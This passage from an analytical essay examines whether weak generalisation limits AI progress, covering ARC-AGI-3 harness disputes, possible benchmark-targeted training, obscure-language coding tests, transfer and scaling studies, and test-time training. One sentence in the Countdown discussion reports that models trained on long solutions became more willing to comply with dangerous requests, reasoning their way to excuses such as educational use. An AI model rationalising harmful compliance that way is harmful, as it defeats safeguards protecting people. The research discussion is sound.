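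OpenAI had pressed for this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness in those runs discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

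GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from different games, though some coverage treated the first score as beating the second. OpenAI used the public set, which is easier. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. If its 38.3% fell in the same proportion, it would score about 22% on the private games, below Opus 5.

ARC Prize wanted a plain harness to measure the model rather than the engineers' ingenuity. People at its testing centre get no briefing or tools, and the foundation argues that a truly general system shouldn't need special help either. It had also seen that such help can be misleading. Researchers it hired built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.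 A standard setup also makes companies' models easier to compare.

Chollet settled most of the dispute by separating two kinds of aid. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out any harness that is made for the test or contains knowledge of its format. He considered a general setting fair if the company didn't develop it for ARC-AGI-3 and offers it to every customer. He accepted that companies would then use different settings, as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

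That seems right for judging generalisation. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a test that takes this memory away from a model partly measures how well it copes without it. The standard scores are still useful for comparing companies, and they rank models differently from the adapter scores. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra led with the adapter.

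The squared formula may also exaggerate the difference. If GPT-6 Astra had finished every level at the same pace, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

The dispute bears on whether weak generalisation is the main thing holding AI back, because some of what looked like poor generalisation in July was lost memory. But lost memory didn't explain the whole shortfall, since GPT-5.6 Sol remained below OpenAI's own estimate for the average human tester even with its reasoning kept. GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness, then scored about eight times what GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the private games with a standard harness, so the model itself must have improved a great deal.

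### How the earlier models failed

In May, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Both models made three kinds of mistake:

- **They saw what an action did but not why it mattered.** In cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never put the two together to copy the target, and scored zero.
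- **They took new games for old ones.** GPT-5.5 decided that one game might be the arcade classic Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its guess that "the central object might be the ball". There was no ball, and the model wasted its moves on the wrong idea.
- **They won a level without understanding it.** In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 believed that clicking teleported its character. It completed the first level in 37 actions anyway. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it went on clicking targets and never recovered.

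The mistake in ka59 is similar to that of the water bird classifier, which relied on a wrong rule that fit most of its examples. Opus 4.7 tended to stick to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others but didn't act on it.

These look like real failures to generalise, because in several runs the model had the information it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. By July, Opus 5 was translating games into algebra and writing its own equations for reflections. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do this before and credited the higher score to stronger logical reasoning. Together with GPT-6 Astra's shorthand, this suggests the newer models had become better at turning separate observations into a theory of the whole game. But a company could also have taught them to do this by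 training them on many similar games.

### Was it practice?

Unlike earlier Claude models, Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. The Decoder describes how a company might have prepared a model without seeing the private games, by building similar puzzles, labelling useful moves and failed attempts, and rewarding the model for exploring and correcting itself. Anthropic may not have done this, and there's no evidence that it trained on the actual test.

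Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games owned by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Because the games are private and much less famous than ARC-AGI-3, a company is less likely to have trained for them. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from about 1.5% to 30.2%. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was what you would expect from training on one genre of puzzle.

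Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, reasonably replied that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on a strange game could be an accident. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Scores on the older tests also hint at targeted practice. Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 on Witness, which uses little-known games, but ARC Prize lists it at 60.4% on the famous ARC-AGI-2, against 90.4% for Opus 5. The tests measure somewhat different skills, and Witness may be too small or noisy to separate the two models, but such practice would still be a simple explanation for the gap.

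The prize competition gives a better idea of how much preparation can achieve. Entrants build systems specifically for the test, and Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and can run without the internet. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the runner-up, says its entry finished only 1.40 points behind. Smaller general-purpose models, with no special adaptation, mostly scored under 6%. The contest uses a separate set of 55 private games, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference alone can't explain such a large gap. People who know what kind of game is coming can evidently build much of the required ability in advance.

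The result still has value despite this kind of preparation, because the private games were new, and a player who has practised on a thousand other games still has to work out the rules and goal of each one. It is good evidence that a model can master more small grid games, but weaker evidence that the model would do as well in an unfamiliar office, where its makers didn't know what sort of problem to prepare it for.

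Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported at the test's launch that Chollet thought any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. It would be unfair for sceptics to dismiss the test simply because models then passed it. But the foundation had also promised to discount, as far as possible, gains that came from targeting the test, and it can't do this reliably when companies keep their training data secret. Although it can ban a harness built for the games, it can't tell from a model's weights which games the model was trained on.

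### ARC Prize's own conclusion, and a test of invention

When the foundation released its 2026 results on December 4, it linked the games to the year's advances in mathematics. According to Faisal, its organisers said frontier AI had shown it could exhaustively work through open problems once someone had stated them formally. They mentioned the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a result OpenAI had reported on the equations of fluid flow. They thought both drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

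This is a more generous reading than they gave in their April paper, where they wrote that reasoning models could automate work only where the model already knew the field well and something could check its answers exactly. They concluded that a model's reasoning was tied to its knowledge, while a person's is not. Later results don't clearly refute that. The mathematics results are consistent with it, because mathematics has both plentiful knowledge and exact checking. The games were meant to provide no familiar knowledge, and the best models mastered them anyway, which counts against the April view unless the models had learned what they needed from similar games.

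The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The test is about the "invention gap", the organisers' term for the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The foundation openly acknowledges that it moves the standard whenever a machine meets it. Its aim is to measure whatever gap remains between machines and people.

It will be hard to decide what counts as a new idea. The breakthrough in the Riemann proof came from combining existing methods, and much human invention also consists of new combinations. If models do badly on the new test, supporters of the single-bottleneck argument could say that invention is the most extreme form of generalisation and that machines still lack it. Others could say that invention is a separate ability, in which case solving generalisation wouldn't be enough to reach human-level ability.

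### Programming in languages that almost nobody uses

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for a test that no company would have a reason to train for. They wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, and asked models to solve them in five languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs are written with eight symbols, which are used to move along a strip of memory and change it. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid that the computer reads in several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions, and Shakespeare programs read like the dialogue of a play.

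All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. But GitHub, the main site for sharing code, lists about 685,000 projects tagged with Python, against 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. A model that understands how to solve a problem and is given the language's manual ought to be able to write the solution. The researchers ran each program on six test cases and counted the problem as solved only if the program passed all six.

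They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the obscure languages, the best result with any method was 11.2%, when GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 80 problems in Befunge-98. Given a single attempt, models solved only problems from the easiest group of 20. No model solved any problem in Whitespace with any method.

Extra help made little difference to the models' accuracy. Giving them three worked examples raised it by an average of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 reached its 11.2% when it was shown what its program had done and allowed up to five attempts. Sharma and Chopra contrast the small gain from examples with earlier work on Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help when they let a model connect a new language to one it knows.

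The researchers conclude that the main problem is the languages' unfamiliarity. In the rarest languages, the models struggled to write valid code. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they had more trouble with the program's logic than with its syntax. The models had the knowledge needed to solve the problems but failed to apply it.

But the languages are deliberately difficult as well as rare, and most professional programmers would also fail to write a sorting routine in Brainfuck on their first attempt. Testing people with the same manual and the same number of tries would show how much of the 89-point drop is specific to models.

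The result may also be out of date. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and that test went from nearly unsolved to solved within months. Scores on this test could have risen as quickly, so the result shouldn't be treated as a limit on what the models of December 2026 can do. If later models did well on it without special training, that would be better evidence of generalisation than their ARC-AGI-3 scores, because companies have little reason to train models on Befunge-98.

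## Does learning in one area carry over to others, and does scale improve it?

Transfer is when learning one task improves performance on another. A model that can sort a list in Python but not in Befunge-98, an obscure programming language, has failed at it. People who expect a breakthrough see such failures as a sign that the model's design is wrong. Their main rivals think the training was too small or too narrow, and expect ordinary methods to reduce the failures as models and training data grow. If the rivals are right, premise 3 of the breakthrough argument is false, because generalisation doesn't depend on a new design.

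### The scaling view

Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) states this view plainly. It describes an animal brain as a mass of neural network, arranged in a mildly clever way, that can learn whatever it needs to. It argues that a bigger network with a better arrangement and more training data does better at many tasks at once, which is why chimps outdo cows and GPT-4 outdoes GPT-2. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods using more computing power and data keep outperforming attempts to program understanding by hand. Sutton doesn't think this vindicates language models, and the essay's mention of a clever arrangement allows for some gains from better designs.

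Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has held a version of the view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still believed it. He lists seven things that matter, with no new theory of learning among them: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and two to do with keeping the calculations numerically stable.

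According to Summify's summary of the interview, he also expects reinforcement learning, which might look narrow at first, to generalise as companies extend it from a few kinds of task to many. He said that early language models trained on narrow kinds of text, such as fan fiction, did badly on other kinds, and that they began to generalise when developers trained them on a broad sweep of the internet.

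Mechanize, a company that builds such training tasks, estimates in its 2025 post *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that this will take tens of thousands of years of task experience. It proposes having models recreate existing software, since a computer can compare the copy with the original, but doubts that this alone would lead to the full automation of work.

Broader training might teach a model a general method for learning new tasks, or it might just leave fewer tasks that are new to the model. Either would make a better product, but in the second case every new ability would need its own training, and the model would still fail at tasks nobody foresaw.

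### How variety can teach a general method

The clearest evidence that training on varied tasks can teach a network a method comes from very small networks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a problem simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task is defined by a hidden list of eight numbers. The network receives other lists of eight numbers, each with an answer calculated by multiplying that list by the hidden one item by item, adding up the products and adding random noise. After seeing up to 16 examples from one task, the network has to predict the answer for the next list. Its weights don't change during this process, so it is learning in context.

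A network could do well in training by memorising. It would store every training task, check which ones fit the examples so far, and predict with a weighted average of them. If E is a stored task's total squared error on the examples, the best weight for it in this experiment is proportional to

e⁻²ᴱ

so a task whose error is larger by 1 counts for about a seventh as much. No method does better on the training tasks, but it fails on a new task, because the right list isn't in the store. The network could instead learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works out the hidden list from the examples. This does slightly worse on the training tasks but works on any task of the kind.

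With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks memorised them. The effect of further training changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more practice on the same tasks pushed a network towards memorising. Above it, more practice led towards ridge regression, a method that works for endlessly many tasks, and the network solved new tasks almost as well as is mathematically possible.

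This is a counterexample to Sutton's claim that nothing in the algorithms favours solutions that work on new problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complicated it is. Storing 64 tasks takes 512 numbers and storing 32,768 takes 262,144, while ridge regression, the general method, is equally complicated however many tasks there are, so it becomes the simpler strategy once the tasks are varied enough. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable constants, predicted the networks' behaviour almost perfectly in three kinds of problem.

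Larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised, presumably because they have more room to memorise. A penalty on large weights reduced the number of tasks needed. Making a model bigger without more varied training could therefore make it generalise worse, which is a reason to treat size and variety separately when discussing "scale".

All the tasks in that experiment came from the same range, so the new ones resembled the old. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained networks on only part of the range. Each task was defined by a hidden list of ten numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the training tasks came from a cap around one pole. Networks trained on a small cap did well only inside it. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees from the pole, they did equally well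 everywhere, including at the opposite pole.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a cap of that size covers about 94% of the sphere. However, networks trained on 45-degree caps, which cover less than 1% of the sphere, already did somewhat better on distant tasks than a perfect memoriser of the cap would have. The hidden rule was always a simple sum of products, so these results don't show that a network which has learned one kind of rule can learn a different kind.

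### What scaling laws leave out

A scaling law is a curve that predicts a model's error from its size and training. The usual form for language models is

error = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. If b were 0.3, ten times as much text would halve the last term. The error is roughly how surprised the model is by each next word, averaged over text like the text it trained on.

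We can use these curves to predict how much the average error will fall, but not how the model reduces it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show why the method matters. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols, generated by a set of rules in which each symbol determines the odds of the next. A network could predict the next symbol by identifying the training rule and recalling its stored odds, or by finding earlier appearances of the current symbol and counting what came next. Only the counting method works for a new rule.

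With few training rules the networks memorised, and with many they learned to count and kept counting. With an intermediate number, they learned to count first and later switched to memorising. Their training error kept falling throughout, but they lost the ability to handle new rules. Halving the distance between the number of rules and the upper limit of this middle range made them keep counting for about four times as long before they switched.

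*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reaches a similar result by calculation. Training error fell with either 10 or 100 training tasks, but error on new tasks fell only with 100 and rose with 10. Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can tell which case those models are closer to, and the answer probably differs from one skill to another.

The familiar scaling laws also cover only pretraining. Patel pointed out to Amodei that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, a gap that matters more as companies do more of it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever thought companies might already use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was relying on what people said on Twitter.

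### Does training in mathematics improve other abilities?

Researchers can measure transfer in real language models by training one on a single subject and testing it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitation: it practised reproducing correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. These are the average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind:

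| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" includes science, coding and planning, and "other tasks" includes conversation and following instructions. (The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.) Gains from both methods carried over to other reasoning, but imitation made performance on other tasks worse. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found the same pattern. It matches the claim in the title of an earlier paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the technical name for imitation.

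Some of the drop in scores may not reflect lost ability. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about false statements, the imitation model scored 2.3%. Guessing would get about half right, so the model probably wasn't answering in the form the test expected.

In 2026, two studies found that earlier experiments had not tested imitation fairly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got the same weak transfer when they trained on about 20,000 worked solutions once. When they went through the solutions eight times, scores in other subjects fell at first but later rose well above where they had started. Qwen3-14B went from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding. Researchers who stop training during the dip will conclude that imitation doesn't transfer.

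Ren and colleagues also trained the model on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains no science or programming, but the model's science score rose to 53.0% and its coding score to 43.8%. They suggest the model learned habits useful in any long problem, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

This is about as close as these studies come to the general skill Sutskever thinks is missing. The gain depended on the model's strength, since weaker models trained on the same long solutions mostly learned to write at length and improved little or not at all. After training, models were also more likely to comply with dangerous requests, because they used the same habits to reason their way to an excuse, such as that the information was for education.

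In the other study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning more data. Reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each problem, while imitation gets one correct solution. They gave imitation the same number of attempts, about 138,000, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. Imitation then did about as well as reinforcement learning on twelve tests outside mathematics, and better with a mixture of examples from two models.

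To find out why, they had another model label the methods used in the solutions, and counted 138 methods. Larger training sets included more of the rare ones, and models trained on those sets used them to solve more questions in other subjects. This fits the small experiments, where variety mattered more than the amount of practice. It suggests that transfer depends heavily on which solutions a model learns from, and less on which of these two training methods it uses. It doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, though, since 90% of the best mixture came from a model already trained with it.

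### Transfer between four subjects

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared more subjects. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model, reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and then tested it on all four. The table shows the gain in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
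| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

In all the logic problems, some speakers always lie and others always tell the truth. Practising them raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as practising mathematics did. The model almost certainly didn't learn mathematics from these problems. Yang and colleagues think it had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that practice of any kind got it to use what it knew. Logic problems and puzzles were probably rarer in pretraining, and practising other subjects helped the model much less with them.

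The science figures need even more caution. The test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, but the model started at around 10% and reached only 19.6% after training on mathematics. Most of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer in the right form. Such studies would be more convincing if they included a control model trained only to finish answers in the right form.

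*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also found that mathematical ability is easy to bring out. Models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading their replies, improved at mathematics nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. The reverse didn't hold, and models got much better at open-ended requests only when another model graded their answers. They improved more when the training requests were also open-ended. If this applies to larger models, success at mathematics won't by itself bring good judgement in tasks with no single right answer.

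Subjects can also interfere with each other. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. In the opposite order, science reached 40.8%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave a logic score of 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for logic alone. Sutton called this kind of interference bad generalisation. Here developers can reduce it by mixing the subjects, without a new learning rule, but they need all the subjects at the start, so mixing doesn't help a system that is given a new job after release.

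### More kinds of practice

If the scaling view is right, training AI agents in more kinds of environment should improve their performance in new ones. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a database or an airline booking system, where the model can take actions and see what happens. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that models' average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978. Much of the gain came from a web-search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Improvement slowed after about 500 environments.

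*EnvFactory* (2026) shows a similar slowdown on a much smaller scale. Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, though the second step was also smaller. The paper suggests that the later environments overlapped more with the earlier ones. If so, the number of environments is a poor measure of their variety, and developers may find it increasingly hard to make environments that are really new.

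Variety in training data can make up for having less of it. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights was trained on 20,000 artificial coding problems of four types. It improved more on mathematics, which wasn't part of its training, than a model trained on 25,000 real contest problems.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that people use "environment scaling" to mean several different things: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with different rules. Only the last trains a model to work out unfamiliar rules. The paper also argues that agents trained in a narrow set of environments often collapse when the rules change. Sutskever sees the same weakness, but the paper differs from him in proposing to fix it with better training environments.

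### Do benchmark scores rise together?

Another approach is to compare existing models' scores on many tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written around the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences among models. That number accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Tests of science, programming, mathematics and everyday reasoning had fairly similar weights in the sum.

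Epoch AI separately compared how pairs of tests rank the same models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten gives a correlation of 0.72 between American students' verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, a college entrance test.

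Companies could produce the same correlations without any transfer between skills, so the correlations don't establish that models have something like general intelligence. Suppose that mathematics and coding were entirely separate skills, and that a company trained each new model in both, raising each score by ten points. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, but if the company then stopped its coding work, only the mathematics score would keep rising.

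Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, and the "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each improvement separately. They are harder to tell apart when the models being compared span many years. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything, so scores on different tests will rise together in either world.

A second, weaker pattern in the data is some evidence for the contingent world. Some models were good at acting on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, while others had the opposite profile. The five models that fit the first profile most strongly were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and by late 2025 this hadn't made Claude exceptional at mathematics. When a weakness like this later disappears, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed it with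 more training in that subject or the model improved generally.

Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. *ADELE technical blog* mentions one study that found a single factor and another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, partly because a single scale of difficulty can't explain why some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology, general intelligence means that abilities are correlated, not that someone has many of them. A model could do well on every known test because its makers had trained it for each one.

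Epoch AI suggests checking whether the common factor predicts scores on an unusual test that nobody has trained for. The ARC-AGI-3 results in the previous section come fairly close to such a check. Several models that nearly matched the leaders on older puzzles scored almost nothing on the new games. The transfer experiments are better evidence, because the researchers chose what each model was trained on. In those experiments, training produced some general improvement and brought a lot of existing knowledge into use, but some skills barely improved unless they were trained directly.

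### Agents that can look things up

In a May 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that the solution has to be a better model. They say that for some inputs no practical change to a model's weights would be enough. A model can't know yesterday's news or the contents of a private file if it has never seen them. It may also be unable to do some calculations exactly, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers. Wang and colleagues say a system should use an outside resource in both cases.

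Many products already do this, but Wang and colleagues require more of what they call an agentic system. It has to:

- recognise that an input is unfamiliar, and in what way;
- choose between at least two responses, of which one adjusts the model and another doesn't;
- use something outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a person;
- check the result, and try another response if it fails.

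Their most useful example is a doctor who asks about a new drug for a type of patient the model knows little about. The model could split the question, look up the drug and the patient group separately, and check whether the combined answer agrees with the evidence. Each part might be familiar enough for the model to handle, even though the whole question is new.

The paper offers a proof that such a system can handle more inputs than the model alone, but describes the result as true almost by definition. If a tool supplies something the model lacks, a system with the tool can do more. Experiments are needed to measure how often real systems pick the right tool.

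Wang and colleagues answer seven objections and concede two. They accept that agents can fail in new ways, because a search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors can build up over many steps. They reply that people can inspect a document or a tool's output, but have no such record to check when a model makes something up. They also withdraw their earlier claim that the agent approach includes everything that improving the model can do. Developers choose the training data and network design before the agent starts work, and no choice the agent makes later can replace those. Wang and colleagues now think that the two approaches overlap and that developers need both.

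They also reject the objection that scaling will solve the problem anyway. They accept that larger models generalise better, but say that no amount of scale will tell a model about an event that happened after its training. That is true, but it is a weak argument about generalisation. By the standard of Ebtekar and colleagues, a model that lacks the necessary information hasn't generalised badly. And when the information is available, something, usually the model, still has to recognise what is unfamiliar, choose a response and make sense of the result, so a weakness in generalisation could reappear in those steps.

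Sharma and Chopra's tests with obscure programming languages show this happening, because the models had the manuals and still failed. They also tried adding a second model to criticise the failed programs, and a three-part system with a planner, a coder and a critic. The extra agents used more computing power and didn't help. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4's score fell from 11.2% with plain feedback to 10.0% with the critic and 8.8% with the three-part system. However, none of these systems meets Wang and colleagues' full definition, and GPT-5.4 is now an old model.

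A stronger model can benefit more from better tools. GPT-6 Astra could already work out most of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it scored nearly full marks only when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. Agent software seems to help most when a model lacks information, memory or a way to check its work, and least when the model can't use what it already has.

### Is a new design needed?

Premise 3 is that current methods will not supply a general mechanism for generalising. If this means that transformers and gradient descent can't learn a method that works beyond their training tasks, the small experiments refute it. If it means that they can't carry useful habits from one subject to another, the Countdown results are strong evidence against it.

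The premise that generalisation is the bottleneck is more plausible as a claim about cost. Transfer in these studies was uneven, and weakest where pretraining had probably given the models little to build on. Sutskever, who expects current methods to peter out, could say that a person who learns one kind of logic puzzle would transfer more of that skill to another, though the evidence on human far transfer should make him cautious. If every field needs its own practice tasks, companies with enough money can still train AI to do a great deal of human work. They would have most trouble with jobs that are rare or hard to simulate, or that change faster than developers can build training for them. A model that needed much less practice would be valuable for those jobs, but these experiments don't show that scaling will produce one.

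Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model has a new design. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish very little about the architecture of their leading models, and Wang and colleagues note that training data is often undisclosed too. The controlled studies mostly used open models with between 4 and 20 billion weights, which are probably far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. When a company's new model suddenly does much better on unfamiliar games, the cause could be size, broader practice, better memory or an unannounced change to the network. A supporter of premise 3 could say that the new design has already arrived, and a supporter of scaling could say that none was needed, but neither could prove it from the published record.

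So the evidence doesn't show that progress has to wait for a new design, though one may be the cheapest way to improve generalisation, or the only way for AI to learn some jobs from little experience. A frontier company could test this more directly by training models that differ only in size, leaving a whole field out of their practice tasks, and publishing how well each did in that field. Pretraining would still have covered the field to some extent, but the results would show whether transfer grows with scale, and how quickly.

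## Which new designs are meant to generalise better, and what have they achieved?

Language models normally learn in training and then work with fixed weights. Several research groups think a system would cope better with unfamiliar problems if it kept adjusting itself as it worked, wrote its rules down, or learned about the world from something other than text. Many have tested their designs on the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, which makes the designs easier to compare. But a design may do well there because its makers fitted it to coloured grids, so it matters whether the same system also works on other tasks.

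### Retraining on the problem at hand

In test-time training, a model changes its weights for each new problem. Every ARC-AGI puzzle comes with a few solved examples, so a system can practise on those before it answers. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Developers pretrain a network on many puzzles and save a copy.
2. Given a new puzzle, the system loads that copy and makes extra practice examples, for instance by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the solved ones.
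3. It trains briefly on the practice examples.
4. It answers several altered versions of the test grid, undoes the alterations and combines the results into a ranked list of answers.
5. It returns to the saved copy before starting the next puzzle.

Three solved examples, each shown in eight orientations and ten colour schemes, give 240 practice examples. To save time, some systems, including the one in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), train only a small set of added weights and leave the main network unchanged.

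There is a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a little labelled data from the new conditions makes it matter less how much those conditions differ from the old ones, and the solved examples are this kind of data.

Teams using test-time training won the first two ARC Prize contests. In 2024, the ARChitects scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In 2025, NVARC, a two-person NVIDIA team, won with 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a language model with only 4 billion weights, according to NVIDIA (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC built on the ARChitects' method and also trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. Its score therefore came from both training before the contest and training on each puzzle.

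The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%. They had switched to a model that starts with a blanked-out answer grid, fills it in and then improves its guesses. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using another system based on test-time training.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no pretraining. It starts with random weights, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 76,000 weights. A system can evidently solve some of these puzzles without earlier training, though Liao and Gu built the symmetries of grids into the network, which counts as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula.

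The method has had some success outside grids. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly verbal reasoning tasks. The model scored 50.5% when it was just shown ten solved examples per task, and briefly retraining it raised accuracy to 57.8%, a useful but modest gain. The extra practice examples are also harder to make in other fields, because rearranging the clauses of a contract may change its meaning, whereas rotating a puzzle still leaves a valid puzzle.

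### Writing, testing and repairing rules

Another approach keeps the network's weights fixed and has the network write a candidate rule, usually as a short program. A computer runs the program on the solved examples, and the network uses the mistakes to write a better one. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop.

Take a puzzle on grids of three by three cells, where 0 is a blank cell and other digits are colours. In both solved examples the top and bottom rows are blank, so only the middle row matters:

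| | Middle row before | Middle row after |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 |
| Second example | 5 7 0 | 0 7 5 |

The model's first program slides the coloured cells to the right-hand edge. This gets the first example right, but on the second it produces 0 5 7, with the cells in the right places but in the wrong order. Given that feedback, the model writes a program that reverses each row, which reproduces both examples.

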